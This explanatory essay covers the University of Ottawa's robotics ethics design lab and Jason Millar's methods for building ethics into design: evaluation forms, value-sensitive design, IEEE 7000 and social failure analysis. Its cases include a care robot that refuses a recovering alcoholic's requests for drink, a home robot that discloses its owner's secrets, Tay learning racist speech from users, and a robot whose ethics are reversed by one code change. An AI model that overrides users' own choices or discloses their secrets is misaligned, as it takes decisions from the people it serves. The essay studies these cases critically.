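# How the Canadian Robotics and AI Ethical Design Lab builds ethics into engineering design

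## The lab and its case for making ethics a design requirement

The Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab (CRAiEDL) is a research lab at the University of Ottawa that develops ways for engineers to handle ethical questions while designing a product. Its director is Jason Millar, an engineer who became a philosopher. In Millar's view, engineers already settle moral questions when they design robots and AI systems, whether or not they think of them as moral. These questions include how fast a self-driving car may approach a person waiting at a crosswalk and whether a dying patient can have a heart implant switched off. Throughout his work, Millar treats ethics as a design requirement. The team writes an ethical condition into the product's specification and can then check the design against it before release.

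The University of Ottawa built the lab around Millar's Canada Research Chair, a federally funded professorship, according to the university's profile, *Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab*. The Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research infrastructure, funds the lab. The lab says it makes "concepts, frameworks, and tools" that students, start-ups, companies and policymakers can use.

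The lab gives no founding date in that profile, but 2019 is a fair guess. The University of Ottawa (2019) announced Millar's chair on 17 June of that year, and the lab appears in an August 2019 list of grants from the Canada Foundation for Innovation's *John R. Evans Leaders Fund*. Its grant, of at most 39,390 Canadian dollars, was the smallest of the four the university received in that round. The university has since renewed the chair, with a programme covering emerging ethical issues, "highly practical" design methods for engineers, and policy.

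Millar earned a degree in engineering physics and designed electronics for aircraft and the International Space Station. According to Carleton University's *Robot Ethics* (2016), he did this until he received a part for a guided bomb and found that his training hadn't taught him how to think about it. He went back to university to study philosophy and finished a doctorate at Queen's University. He also did two internships in clinical bioethics, according to the Ian R. Kerr Archive's *Jason Millar*, which may be why his arguments about robots so often start from the treatment of patients.

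The lab's best-documented project concerns government software. Since 2019, Canadian federal departments have had to rate, from one to four, the risk of any automated system that helps make administrative decisions, and to commission a peer review if the score is two or higher. Nobody in government had run such a review. The University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government* describes how Millar and the social scientist Kelly Bronson, who now leads the lab with him, looked for precedents abroad and found none. They drew on privacy assessments, environmental assessments and research ethics boards to design a model process, then tested it with several departments. Their 2020 report became a key source for the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) published in January 2025.

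Design requirements are supposed to make late checks, such as this peer review of a nearly finished system, less necessary. The case for requirements comes mostly from Millar's own papers, and the most important of them, from 2016, is older than the lab.

### Why a requirement and not only a review

In the autumn of 2016, the US road safety regulator asked makers of automated vehicles to report voluntarily on fifteen design requirements. One was "ethical considerations", by which it meant conflicts among values. According to *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020), some manufacturers and engineering bodies replied that they had no engineering method for meeting such a requirement, however good the idea. A year later, the regulator dropped the requirement.

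Without a method, it is easy to leave ethics to somebody else. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022) found that many of their computing students at Northeastern University who accepted that design choices raise moral concerns still thought compliance or oversight boards should deal with those concerns later.

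A design exercise by Millar and colleagues helps to show what is wrong with that. It concerns what a car should do when it is travelling at 25 miles per hour, 100 feet from a crosswalk, and a pedestrian standing at the edge has a 20% probability of stepping out. At a steady speed, the car would reach the crosswalk in 2.7 seconds. Slowing down would delay the passenger unnecessarily four times in five.

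Suppose the team decides that the pedestrian's safety justifies the delay, and specifies that whenever someone is waiting, the car must keep to a speed from which it can stop short of the crosswalk while braking at no more than 3 metres per second squared (an illustrative figure). Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so a car travelling at 25 miles per hour must start slowing about 68 feet before the crosswalk. By 30 feet, it must be down to about 16.5 miles per hour. An engineer can test this by running the car towards a dummy at the kerb and recording a pass or a fail.

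Suppose instead that the team tunes the car for travel time, and a reviewer brings up the pedestrian once the car is finished. The team has to rework the speed rule and repeat the track tests. If the sensors cannot pick out a standing person at 68 feet, the team also has to change the hardware.

Two of Millar's co-authors have worked on a real version of the problem. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues started from human values and derived a speed controller for a crosswalk that the car could not fully see. The controller sets the car's acceleration based on the software's estimate of how likely it is that a pedestrian is crossing. They then ran it on an experimental vehicle on a closed road, showing that engineers can take a design from human values to a track test for at least one manoeuvre.

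It is harder to say how much a late change costs in general. Canada's guide for peer reviewers defines a "major issue" as one that often requires substantial changes before the system can launch, and it places the review after most of the system is built. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes a different problem. In a case study with a telemedicine company, the ethical analysis began after the business purpose was fixed, and management was reluctant to change it, so even valid concerns may not lead to changes if a reviewer raises them late.

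Review is still useful. A reviewer can examine the actual system, which nobody can do at the specification stage, and may catch a problem that no one thought to write a requirement for. Millar's experience with the federal project suggests that even a review needs early planning. Outside software vendors have to spend time producing documents for the reviewers, and he advises departments to budget for that when they buy.

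### Value-sensitive design and mediation analysis

Value-sensitive design is a method that brings human values into technical design through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning developed it for information systems, and Millar's approach derives mainly from it.

The conceptual investigation is largely desk work. The team lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the product affects, including people who never use it. It then works out what values such as safety or privacy mean in this setting and where they conflict. At the crosswalk, the pedestrian wants to get across and the passenger wants to get home, and letting either go first delays the other.

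In the empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys or observation to find out what those people care about and how they behave. The findings can overturn the team's desk work. Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of students who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group first read a standard list of ethical principles and named privacy as the most important issue. The other group visited the shop without reading the list and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and were willing to share their location in exchange. This was a small classroom comparison, but it shows how a ready-made list can lead a team to overlook what users care about most.

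In the technical investigation, teams examine which of the product's features support or obstruct the values in question and how the design could be better. For the car, this covers sensor range, braking and the speed rule. Teams are supposed to go back and forth among the three investigations, because a technical limit can reopen a conceptual question.

Mediation analysis, which comes from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, is a method for working out at the design stage how a product will shape its users' actions and choices. Verbeek's premise is that technologies change what people perceive and do, so a specification that covers only the product's function leaves out part of its effect. Designers should also make "an informed prediction of its future mediating role" and judge that role morally. For instance, a car that always gives way might teach pedestrians to step out without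 looking, an effect a designer could have foreseen even though no one asked for it.

Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, draws on both methods to create a procedure that helps design teams judge how a robot should handle morally loaded decisions. He takes from Verbeek the idea that products can give "material answers to moral questions", and he calls it paternalism when a product gives an answer that its user should have had a say in. He also follows Verbeek in considering more than the person who operates the device. A heart implant, for example, changes the moral situation of the patient's partner and physician as well as the patient, and Millar counts all three as moral users.

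He borrows the step of turning a value into a requirement from value-sensitive design, and says his own argument could be read as an example of that method. He starts with the value of autonomy, examines it in several imagined cases of robot use, and concludes that designers must not subject users to morally problematic paternalism. He acknowledges that such a general rule gives designers limited help.

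Millar thinks an evaluation could also include a third method, opinion polling, as the Open Roboethics initiative practised it. The group asked people about a self-driving car that must kill either a child or its own passenger, and 77% said that engineers had no moral authority to decide the outcome. Millar uses the poll only as evidence of what users expect. Even if 99% of users preferred to sacrifice the child, he writes, that would not give designers the right to program the car that way.

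Millar thinks value-sensitive design and mediation analysis are good at identifying ethical issues, but he doubts that they offer a practical way to decide how serious each issue is and what design response would be acceptable. He proposes using proportionality, an idea from health research ethics under which greater potential harm to users calls for closer scrutiny and stricter requirements.

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins had argued that trained ethicists should do this scrutinising as members of design teams, saying that a little ethics teaching cannot turn an engineer into a competent evaluator. Millar agrees that ethicists are the best judges of hard problems but thinks there are too few of them for every team. He points out that hospitals train nurses and doctors to manage common cases and call an ethicist for the rest. An ethicist could likewise write a standard process for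 engineers designing an implant's on/off switch, with warnings where a choice affects how a patient dies. Millar accepts that engineers would miss some things, provided those misses cause little harm.

Critics most often tell him that this kind of evaluation is onerous and that the market could decide which products succeed. He replies that devices which make moral decisions create a new kind of design problem, and that a sound evaluation gives manufacturers products people will accept. His reply is plausible, but he offers no cost or sales figures to support it, and he acknowledges that the procedure still needs to be validated in real design rooms.

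By 2020 Millar's complaint about value-sensitive design had become more practical. He and his colleagues described the method as too open-ended for engineers, who would "likely, and reasonably" reject a practice that was not efficient, reliable and consistent. They set out to "tame" the method with a fixed sequence of steps and fill-in worksheets that require little knowledge of ethics.

### The IEEE 7000 standard

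IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering body IEEE published in 2021 after five years of work, also turns values into requirements. Spiekermann, the project's vice-chair, makes much the same criticism of value-sensitive design, that it has no process a company could follow from start to finish. The standard provides one, which takes much more work than Millar's.

A team and its stakeholders begin by asking how the system would affect people if it came into wide use, what it would do to their character over time, and which principles the team is unwilling to see damaged. For one telemedicine start-up, students identified 54 ways its platform could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote. The team groups the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the more specific qualities that make them up, such as informed consent. It draws on law and philosophy to fill gaps, then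 writes an "ethical value requirement" for each quality. For consent, the requirement might be that users can easily agree to the processing of their data, with information that is instantly accessible and understandable to a layperson. Where possible, the team adds a testable threshold. Engineers then list what could stop the system from meeting the requirement and design a control against each threat. A register links every control to the value it serves.

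An auditor could follow that chain years later, which Millar's worksheets don't allow. But the approach requires a company to make large changes to how it works. The technology chief of a UNICEF platform that tried it described an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, though he said he would use it again. Most of the case studies come from Spiekermann's own group, so outside evidence would help.

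### When values conflict

A team that has completed these steps may still not know which value should take priority. Under the IEEE standard, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values by importance, using criteria that include the good of society and existing ethical guidelines. The law can also move a value up the list. In the fashion shop, customers might rank helpfulness above privacy, but data protection law might reverse that order.

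Ranking values helps a company decide what to build first. It helps less at the crosswalk, where Millar and colleagues describe a conflict between the pedestrian's mobility and the passenger's. Because the same value is on both sides, its rank can't determine whose mobility should take priority.

Their framework offers three ways to resolve such a tension. A team can dissolve it with a design that satisfies both sides, such as a footbridge over the road. It can compromise with a design that partly satisfies each side, such as a car that slows without always stopping. Or it can make a tradeoff and satisfy one value at the expense of the other. The framework intentionally provides no formula for choosing among these options. Its designers want engineers to reason through them more critically than they otherwise would.

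Millar's 2016 paper describes what he calls hard moral cases. These are decisions with serious moral consequences for the person affected, where each option is better in some respects and worse in others, and there may be no truth about which is better overall. Using a formula to decide would only hide the choice, so Millar asks who is entitled to make it. Often that is the user. Leaving the choice to the user works best when the consequences fall mainly on them, as with a patient who wants an implant switched off. It doesn't work at the crosswalk, because letting the passenger choose the car's speed would give the pedestrian no say.

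## Deciding when a robot must consult its user

A robot that asked its user about everything would be useless, so designers need a way to tell which decisions belong to the user. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, Millar identifies these decisions by two features. They have direct and significant moral consequences for the user, and the established norms of the setting call for the user's input. For example, a nurse whose patient has consented to a course of intensive care can choose among many drugs without asking again, but must consult the patient if the course of treatment changes. Millar wants designers to apply the same standard to robots.

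He turns this into a twelve-field form for a design team to fill in, which he calls a sketch. He was at Carleton University when he published it.

The argument uses four imagined cases. Sarah's self-driving car cannot brake in time for a child who has tripped in front of a tunnel. It could swerve into the wall, killing Sarah, but it drives on and kills the child. Jibo, a home robot that Steve bought to help him with dating, tells his date sensitive stories about him without his knowledge. C-bot, a care robot, refuses to bring more alcohol to Mia, an alcoholic recovering at home from a bad fall. Jane, who is dying of cancer, wants her implanted heart defibrillator switched off so that it won't shock her as she dies, but the physician who oversees it refuses.

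### The robot as a moral proxy

A moral proxy is a person or device that makes a hard moral decision on someone else's behalf. C-bot must either bring Mia the drink or not, and Millar argues that if its designers settle this without asking her, the robot acts as her moral proxy. Well into the twentieth century, physicians routinely made such decisions for their patients, including how they would die. Medicine has since rejected that practice as paternalism. Millar sees little reason to let designers do the same to users, and he bases his rule against problematic paternalism on this comparison.

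The argument rests mainly on a comparison with medicine. *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, Millar's doctoral thesis, calls the proxy a "useful metaphor" because it lets designers borrow norms that bioethics has worked out. He described some of those norms in an article for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). Doctors turn to a proxy only when they have failed to involve the patient, and they now prefer a relative to a physician, even though the physician knows more medicine. An ideal proxy makes no decisions and only passes on what the patient would want. By that standard, a factory setting is a poor proxy because whoever chose it has never met the patient. But Millar thinks a well-designed device might come closer to the ideal than a relative, whose emotions and biases can interfere.

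In *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues (2019) also want technologists to learn from patient autonomy, but they point out a difference between medicine and most technology. In medicine, a professional explains the options, judges whether the patient is fit to decide, and carries out the decision. Most technology has no such professional, and users carry out their decisions themselves. Their fictional patient, Joe, has early dementia and a defibrillator. He asks his doctor to turn it off at the next visit, then goes home and changes his mind. Because the doctor controls the device, Joe loses nothing by changing his mind. If he had been able to switch it off himself, he could have acted on a wish that he soon dropped.

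Jane's case fits the argument less neatly than the others because her physician is the one overruling her. He thinks deactivating the device would amount to assisted suicide, so a designer could help her only by letting her switch it off without him. In a 2015 article, Millar favours giving patients more direct control over their devices' settings, partly because they would then have to understand what they were agreeing to. But the same control would remove the safeguard that protected Joe.

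Other critics doubt that robots are proxies at all. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and flags possible heart attacks to the operator, who makes the decision. They think ordinary safety features are enough for most machines that could hurt someone. C-bot's drink limit stops Mia from doing something she wants to do and would otherwise be free to do in her own home. A manufacturer might call the limit an ordinary safety feature, like the guard on a lawnmower, but the comparison is weak because a guard doesn't stop the owner from mowing the lawn.

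Millar doesn't need C-bot to be a moral agent. He treats the robot as if it were a person only to evaluate it, and makes no claim about its inner life. Some researchers who want robots to reason about ethics would still limit what a robot can decide alone. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Adam Poulsen would let care robots adapt to each patient's values, but only within situations fixed in advance. Susan and Michael Anderson recommend keeping a human involved where people disagree about the ethics, as people surely would about Mia's next drink.

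### Five specifications for the tool

Before sketching his form, Millar sets out five specifications for any tool of this kind, including that it should be proportional, in the sense he borrows from health research ethics, and that it should centre on the user. A drink limit is a sensible precaution against lawsuits for the manufacturer, but Mia agreed to have the robot so that she could live normally at home, and now finds that she can't. Conventional user-centred design could miss this, because it mostly deals with whether people find a product easy to operate.

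The third specification is that the tool accept that people attribute thoughts and feelings to robots. Even roboticists who know exactly how a machine works do this. Millar therefore wants the team to judge a robot's conduct as if a person were doing the same job. He takes the idea from Laurel Riek and Don Howard, who proposed in a 2014 code of ethics for human–robot interaction that robots show people at least as much respect as human actors would, "to the extent feasible". Millar notices that manufacturers could use "feasible" to excuse a great deal. For example, a manufacturer could argue that a robot built to charm Steve's dates can't feasibly tell them the truth.

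Fourth, the tool should help designers satisfy that code. For problems of autonomy, Millar picks out four of its principles: respect for people's emotional needs, as much transparency about the robot's programming as is reasonable, trustworthy design, and informed consent to the interaction. Finally, the tool should help designers tell acceptable features from unacceptable ones. A feature counts as acceptable if it includes an appropriate response to the ethical issues it raises.

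### Filling in the form for C-bot

Millar completes all twelve fields for Mia's case. His entries, shortened, are these:

| Field | Entry for C-bot |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Identify features that reduce the user's autonomy, especially through problematic paternalism |
| 2. Relevant principles | The four principles on emotional needs, transparency, trustworthy design and informed consent |
| 3. Description of the robot | A social robot that helps patients recover at home. It cleans, fetches meals, helps with bathing, dressing and some medications, and collects health data through conversation |
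| 4. User experience | Mia, 43, is an alcoholic who lives alone. She has a broken pelvis and arm and can barely move. Within a week she is asking for more and more alcohol, and C-bot "cuts her off" |
| 5. Design feature involved | The logic that decides how much of a regulated substance to dispense. It covers medicines, tobacco and alcohol; the alcohol settings are at issue |
| 6. Designer's interests | Avoiding legal liability and preventing harm during recovery. Some designers also think users shouldn't drink heavily at all |
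| 7. Harms and benefits to the user | Frustration, anger and possible withdrawal symptoms. Mia can't live her normal home life, and C-bot decides for her how much she may drink. She is less likely to fall again |
| 8. Other stakeholders' interests | Her healthcare team wants to balance her normal life against her healing, and sees a high risk of re-injury |
| 9. Comparable human relationships | A nurse accommodates such requests within reason, unless this does more harm than good. A personal caregiver doesn't generally restrict the person's choices |
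| 10. General design responses | (a) Give the user minimal information and let designers, experts or policymakers set the limit. (b) Give her detailed information, but let them set it. (c) Give her detailed information and let her set it in consultation with experts. (d) Give her detailed information and let her set or override it alone |
| 11. Technical limitations | None that rules out any of these responses |
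| 12. Acceptable design features | Response (c) or (d), with a safeguard |

The form has no numerical scores or weights, so the team fills in the last field by reasoning from the first eleven. Millar argues that the harm of refusing Mia is serious enough to make (c) the minimum. She is in her own home, where a caregiver is a better model for C-bot than a hospital nurse, and even a visiting nurse would only recommend that she drink less. Since C-bot is there to let her live normally, and her normal life includes heavy drinking, he also accepts (d).

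Without a robot, Mia might at some point become too drunk to walk to the kitchen for another drink. C-bot could therefore ask her to perform an equally difficult task and refuse to bring the drink if she fails, a safeguard that protects the manufacturer.

Millar's treatment of the risk of injury is less convincing. He gives it less weight because a drunk Mia would be in danger with or without C-bot. But by his own account, C-bot lets her leave hospital far earlier than she otherwise could. Without the robot she would still be on a ward, where drinking this much would presumably be difficult. A team that took the hospital as its baseline could reasonably settle on (c) and reject (d).

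Millar expects such disagreements. He compares the form to the work of research ethics boards, whose verdicts also vary with local norms and depend on experience that nobody can write down. He doesn't present his answer about alcoholics and home care as definitive. The form is also clearly a draft, since the field on technical limitations, for instance, refers the reader to the wrong field for the list of design responses.

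Whether a robot must consult its user depends largely on which human relationship the team chooses as a model. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on applying ethical rules while a robot is running, uses the example of a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for diabetes patients on a strict diet. Staff are nearby and the robot can call them. A nurse is the natural model, so a team using Millar's form might well let the robot refuse a patient a dessert.

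### Addiction and the right to decide

Mia's addiction may weaken the autonomy that Millar wants to protect. He treats heavy drinking as another hard moral case that she must decide for herself, and the form has no field for whether she is fit to decide. His safeguard checks whether she could have reached the kitchen, which is a poor guide to her judgement.

In medicine, Burton and colleagues explain, only a patient with "decisional capacity" can give informed consent, and people can lose that capacity for a time, for example under sedation. They propose that designers also consider whether something, such as drunkenness, may keep users from acting in a way they will later be happy with. One remedy is a kind of advance directive, in which people restrict their own future choices while they are clear-headed, for example by setting a 15-minute delay on their messages. Mia could agree on a limit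 with her nurse in the morning and have C-bot enforce it at night, which would be a binding version of response (c).

Mia might still demand at night that C-bot lift the limit. In medicine, a patient can withdraw consent at any point, but only while she has the capacity to decide, so the medical model favours keeping the limit once Mia is clearly drunk. The model is less helpful when she is sober and craving a drink.

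A more radical critic would reject Millar's premise, drawing on Conly's argument in *Against Autonomy* that people choose so irrationally that stopping them from acting on their decisions would often serve their goals better. Mia, for example, presumably wants her pelvis to heal. But Conly defends coercion by governments, and a company worried about being sued has a much weaker claim to be acting for Mia's good.

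The Open Roboethics initiative asked its readers about a very similar case. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to quit, and about a severely obese stroke patient who asks for junk food. More than three-quarters of respondents wanted the robot to obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if somebody else owned it. Mia rents C-bot at her healthcare team's suggestion, but Millar's form has no question about who owns the robot or pays for it. One respondent suggested that the patient and doctor go through the programming together, which is close to response (c).

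People in care homes have similarly distinguished between a resident's wishes and their safety. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), every stakeholder group agreed that residents could refuse to attend therapy when a robot reminded them. But one participant said that safety came first when staff might be unable to find a resident.

### Who can change the settings

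If Mia can change C-bot's limit, other people may be able to as well. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested how easily a programmer could reverse a robot's ethics. They used two small humanoid robots. One played a person choosing between two buttons without knowing which one earned a reward. The other robot had this information. It predicted which button the "person" was heading for, worked out the result of each of five possible actions, and pointed to the correct button whenever the "person" was heading for the wrong one.

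The researchers then changed the one line of code that calculated how desirable each outcome was. One version made the robot try to get the reward for itself, and another made it direct the "person" to the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that there are serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They also think the best protection against careless or malicious adjustment is to give users no ethics settings.

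For Mia, that would mean a fixed limit, which Millar calls paternalism. The experiment does not settle the matter. Anyone who can rewrite a robot's code can make it do harm, and C-bot's drink limit is much simpler than a system that predicts what people will do. But C-bot uses the same logic to dispense prescription medicines, and a wrong setting there could be far more dangerous. A team could let Mia adjust the alcohol limit after confirming her identity and lock the limits on her medicines. Millar's form would allow this but doesn't prompt anyone to consider it.

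### The tunnel poll and the child in the road

Millar expects many engineers to regard all four cases as perfectly acceptable design. His evidence that users would disagree is the Open Roboethics poll on the tunnel case, in which he says 77% rejected engineers' authority.

The 77% figure needs some care, partly because the poll was open to any reader of Robohub (2014), a robotics website, so the respondents selected themselves. According to the Open Roboethics Institute's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?*, 93 men and 20 women took part. The published results contain no yes-or-no question about engineers' authority. When asked who should determine the car's response, 44% of respondents chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer. The 77% appears to be the sum of the first two figures.

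Millar was also closely involved in the poll: he helped to pose the questions and co-wrote the analysis, and the institute's profile lists him as its Chief Ethics Analyst. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, which introduced the case, he told readers that who decides is as ethically important as what they decide, then invited them to vote. Question framing can also bias results, as *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) discusses in relation to polls on military drones. The result is decent evidence that some people interested in robots don't want designers to decide alone, but a manufacturer can't use it to infer what its customers think, let alone what the public thinks.

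In the Open Roboethics Institute's *My (autonomous) car, my safety*, 55% of the reasons for letting the passenger decide were about the freedom to make a life-or-death decision. Respondents who wanted lawmakers to decide cited impartiality, democratic legitimacy or having the same rules for every car.

Those are good reasons to doubt that Sarah should decide, because the child, like the pedestrian at the crosswalk, has no say. Millar argues for consulting her because she might choose to die to save the child, and 36% of the poll's respondents said the car should swerve. But if Sarah controls the setting, she can also choose that the child dies. The analogy with medicine fails here because a patient's consent covers risks to the patient and gives nobody permission to kill a bystander. The child counts as a moral user in Millar's sense, but would appear on the form only under "other stakeholders",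 as a possible reason to limit Sarah's control.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) treats everyone on the road as having a claim to safety. The car needs a rule for cases in which it can't satisfy every claim, and human experts decide during design which facts make a claim stronger. They might always put a child pedestrian's safety ahead of the passenger's. The child's claim then counts in the car's decision, but the experts still choose the rule.

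*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both settings chosen by passengers and settings imposed on everyone, and concludes that cars should have none. But in the tunnel case, a car without a setting that brakes in its lane still kills the child. More recently, Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviewed a book in which Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. For the tunnel case, their position is more persuasive than Millar's appeal to the user.

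### The HRI Value Compass

In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 papers on social robots in healthcare, education and the home, discussed the results with ethics experts, and built a newer web tool for designers, the HRI Value Compass. Researchers using it answer questions about who will use the robot, where and why, and then work through 26 topics grouped under eight values, such as privacy, dignity and agency.

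Unlike Millar's form, the Compass has been tested with its intended users. Of the 46 researchers and students recruited, 20 finished, taking an average of 70 minutes to complete two scenarios and the questionnaires. They rated its usability at 68.38 out of 100, about average for digital tools. They mostly agreed that it made them think about parts of a scenario they hadn't considered (4.10 out of 5), but were lukewarm about using it in their own studies (2.90).

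The Compass is better than Millar's form at finding issues, but it doesn't help a team choose between responses (c) and (d). Abbo and colleagues put moral dilemmas outside the scope of their work, and the tool ends with a summary of the user's own answers. A team could use it to fill in the harms and interests on Millar's form, and then use the form to compare designs. The questions about privacy would be especially useful for C-bot. The robot collects health data and tracks how much Mia drinks, and none of Millar's entries covers who can see that record. The experts Abbo and colleagues consulted worried that data from elderly care centres could reach insurance companies.

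## Finding social failures before release

Millar's 2016 form starts from a design feature that somebody already suspects of causing trouble, such as C-bot's drink limit. A team also needs a way to find problems nobody suspects. Engineers routinely look for physical defects by listing how each part could break. In "Social Failure Modes in Technology and the Ethics of AI", his chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2020), Millar proposes that they look for social defects the same way. The handbook came out in July 2020, about a year after the university announced his chair, so the chapter dates from the lab's time.

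### What counts as a social failure

Millar argues that products can break because of social defects, just as they can because of mechanical or electrical ones. A social failure is a failure caused by a social defect that the product's design did not account for. He also proposes a taxonomy of social failure modes, which are the underlying causes of these failures. He thinks engineers who understand the causes should be able to anticipate some social failures before release and make them rarer or less severe.

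The chapter begins with a physical failure, the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed into the St Lawrence River in 1907 and killed 75 workers. The main cause was the consulting engineer's poor design, according to the handbook's online reading list, *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*. Near the end, Millar discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating racist and misogynistic remarks less than a day after its release on Twitter in 2016. Tay could read and answer messages, but its design took too little account of what strangers would try to teach it.

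The reading list for Millar's chapter also includes articles on Google Glass, a computer worn like eyeglasses. David Pogue, writing in Scientific American in 2013, thought the biggest obstacle to its acceptance was the smugness of its wearers and the discomfort of everyone else, who might be on camera at any moment. Testing whether the camera worked would not have revealed this problem.

Del Frate (2012), in *Failure of Engineering Artifacts*, found that many engineers share a traditional definition of "failure" but still count events that don't fit it, so applying the word to social problems may be less of a stretch than it seems. It also has a practical advantage, because a problem called a "failure" goes on the same list as a cracked weld and somebody has to deal with it.

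The comparison with bridges is also weaker because everyone agrees that a bridge should stay up, but people can disagree about whether a social failure has happened. When C-bot refuses Mia a drink, she thinks the robot isn't working, while the manufacturer's lawyers think it is. A team therefore has to decide whose expectations count before it can list the ways a robot could violate them.

Some researchers treat robots' errors and breakdowns as opportunities to improve design, and don't want to eliminate every failure. Muravyov and Cila examine this work in *Designing with Fallibility*. The approach is reasonable for a prototype in a laboratory, but much less so for a robot that handles somebody's medicines at home.

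### How FMEA ranks failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard engineering procedure for listing how each part of a design can fail, what the effects would be, and which failures to fix first. Engineers have used it since 1949, according to Shalaleh Rismani's 2022 talk on adapting it to social failures, *How Do AI Systems "break" Socially and Ethically*. Rismani and AJung Moon had proposed such a "social FMEA" in 2021, building on Millar's definition.

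Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the ordinary procedure. The team lists everything the product has to do and how each function could go wrong. For each of these failure modes, it describes the effect and scores the severity from 1 to 10. It then identifies the cause and scores how likely the failure is to occur. Finally, it lists the controls that might reveal the failure and scores how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

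risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the highest numbers first. A detection score of 10 must mean that the failure is very hard to catch, because otherwise failures that are harder to catch would get lower priority.

Millar uses "failure mode" slightly differently than FMEA does. He means an underlying cause, which FMEA records separately. An engineer combining the two methods would put Millar's social failure modes in FMEA's column for causes.

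### A medication reminder in front of a visitor

The following example and its scores are invented and do not describe the lab's procedure. Suppose C-bot reminds Mia to take her tablets by saying the drug's name aloud. The drug is a well-known treatment for alcoholism, and one afternoon C-bot names it while her boss is visiting.

| FMEA entry | C-bot's reminder |
|---|---|
| Function | Remind Mia to take her medicine |
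| Failure mode | C-bot names the medicine in front of a visitor |
| Effect | Her boss learns that she is an alcoholic |
| Cause | The designers assumed that patients would be alone |
| Existing control | Home trials before release, always with one person in the room |

A nurse on the design team gives this a severity of 7. She has seen many visitors in patients' homes, so she scores occurrence at 6. The home trials would almost certainly miss the problem, so detection scores an 8. The risk priority number is 7 × 6 × 8 = 336.

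The team then changes C-bot so that it says only that Mia has a message and sends the name of the medicine to her phone. The team also adds a visitor to the home trials. Severity stays at 7, because a disclosure would hurt Mia as much as before, but occurrence falls to 2 and detection to 3, so the new number is 42.

An engineer on the same team might have scored the original design differently. He agrees that the trials would miss the problem, but he considers it a moment's embarrassment and assumes patients with broken bones get few visitors. The nurse and the engineer agree about a second failure, in which C-bot spills hot soup.

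| Failure | Scored by | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the medicine | Nurse | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Naming the medicine | Engineer | 3 | 3 | 8 | 72 |
| Spilling hot soup | Both | 6 | 5 | 4 | 120 |
| Naming the medicine, after the change | Nurse | 7 | 2 | 3 | 42 |

If the team has time to fix only one problem, it would fix the reminder under the nurse's scores and the soup under the engineer's. The two sets of scores differ by four points on severity and three on occurrence, but multiplying the scores produces a nearly fivefold difference in priority.

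The team can settle the disagreement over occurrence by counting visitors in patients' homes. Severity is harder to settle because it depends on what losing her privacy would mean to Mia, who isn't part of the team's discussion. Millar's argument for consulting users applies here, so patients like her should help set the severity score.

Robotics researchers have a partial remedy. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023), a survey of research on human–robot interaction, describes a taxonomy by Tian and Oviatt that distinguishes social failures from failures to perform a task. The taxonomy rates each failure's functional and social severity separately. The reminder has almost no functional severity, since Mia takes her tablet. With separate scores, an engineer could record that without also rating the social harm as small.

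Multiplying the scores can also give a rare disaster a low rank. Suppose C-bot could tell Mia's violent former partner that she is alone and can barely move. With a severity of 10, an occurrence of 1 and a detection score of 5, this failure gets 50 points and ranks well below the soup failure. A sensible team would review every failure with a very high severity score, whatever its total.

### What practitioners thought in 2022

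In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning about FMEA and a second safety method. The participants came from six companies, four of them large multinationals. Only two of the 30 were engineers, so the results reflect the views of researchers, advisers and managers more than those of the designers Millar wants to reach.

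The second method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses that stakeholders want to avoid. Analysts map which people and components control which others, and what feedback each controller receives. They then look for control actions that could be unsafe, such as those that come at the wrong time, and work out what could cause them. In Mia's case, the loss is her privacy, and the unsafe action is a spoken reminder while somebody else is listening. This happens because C-bot has no information about who is in the room.

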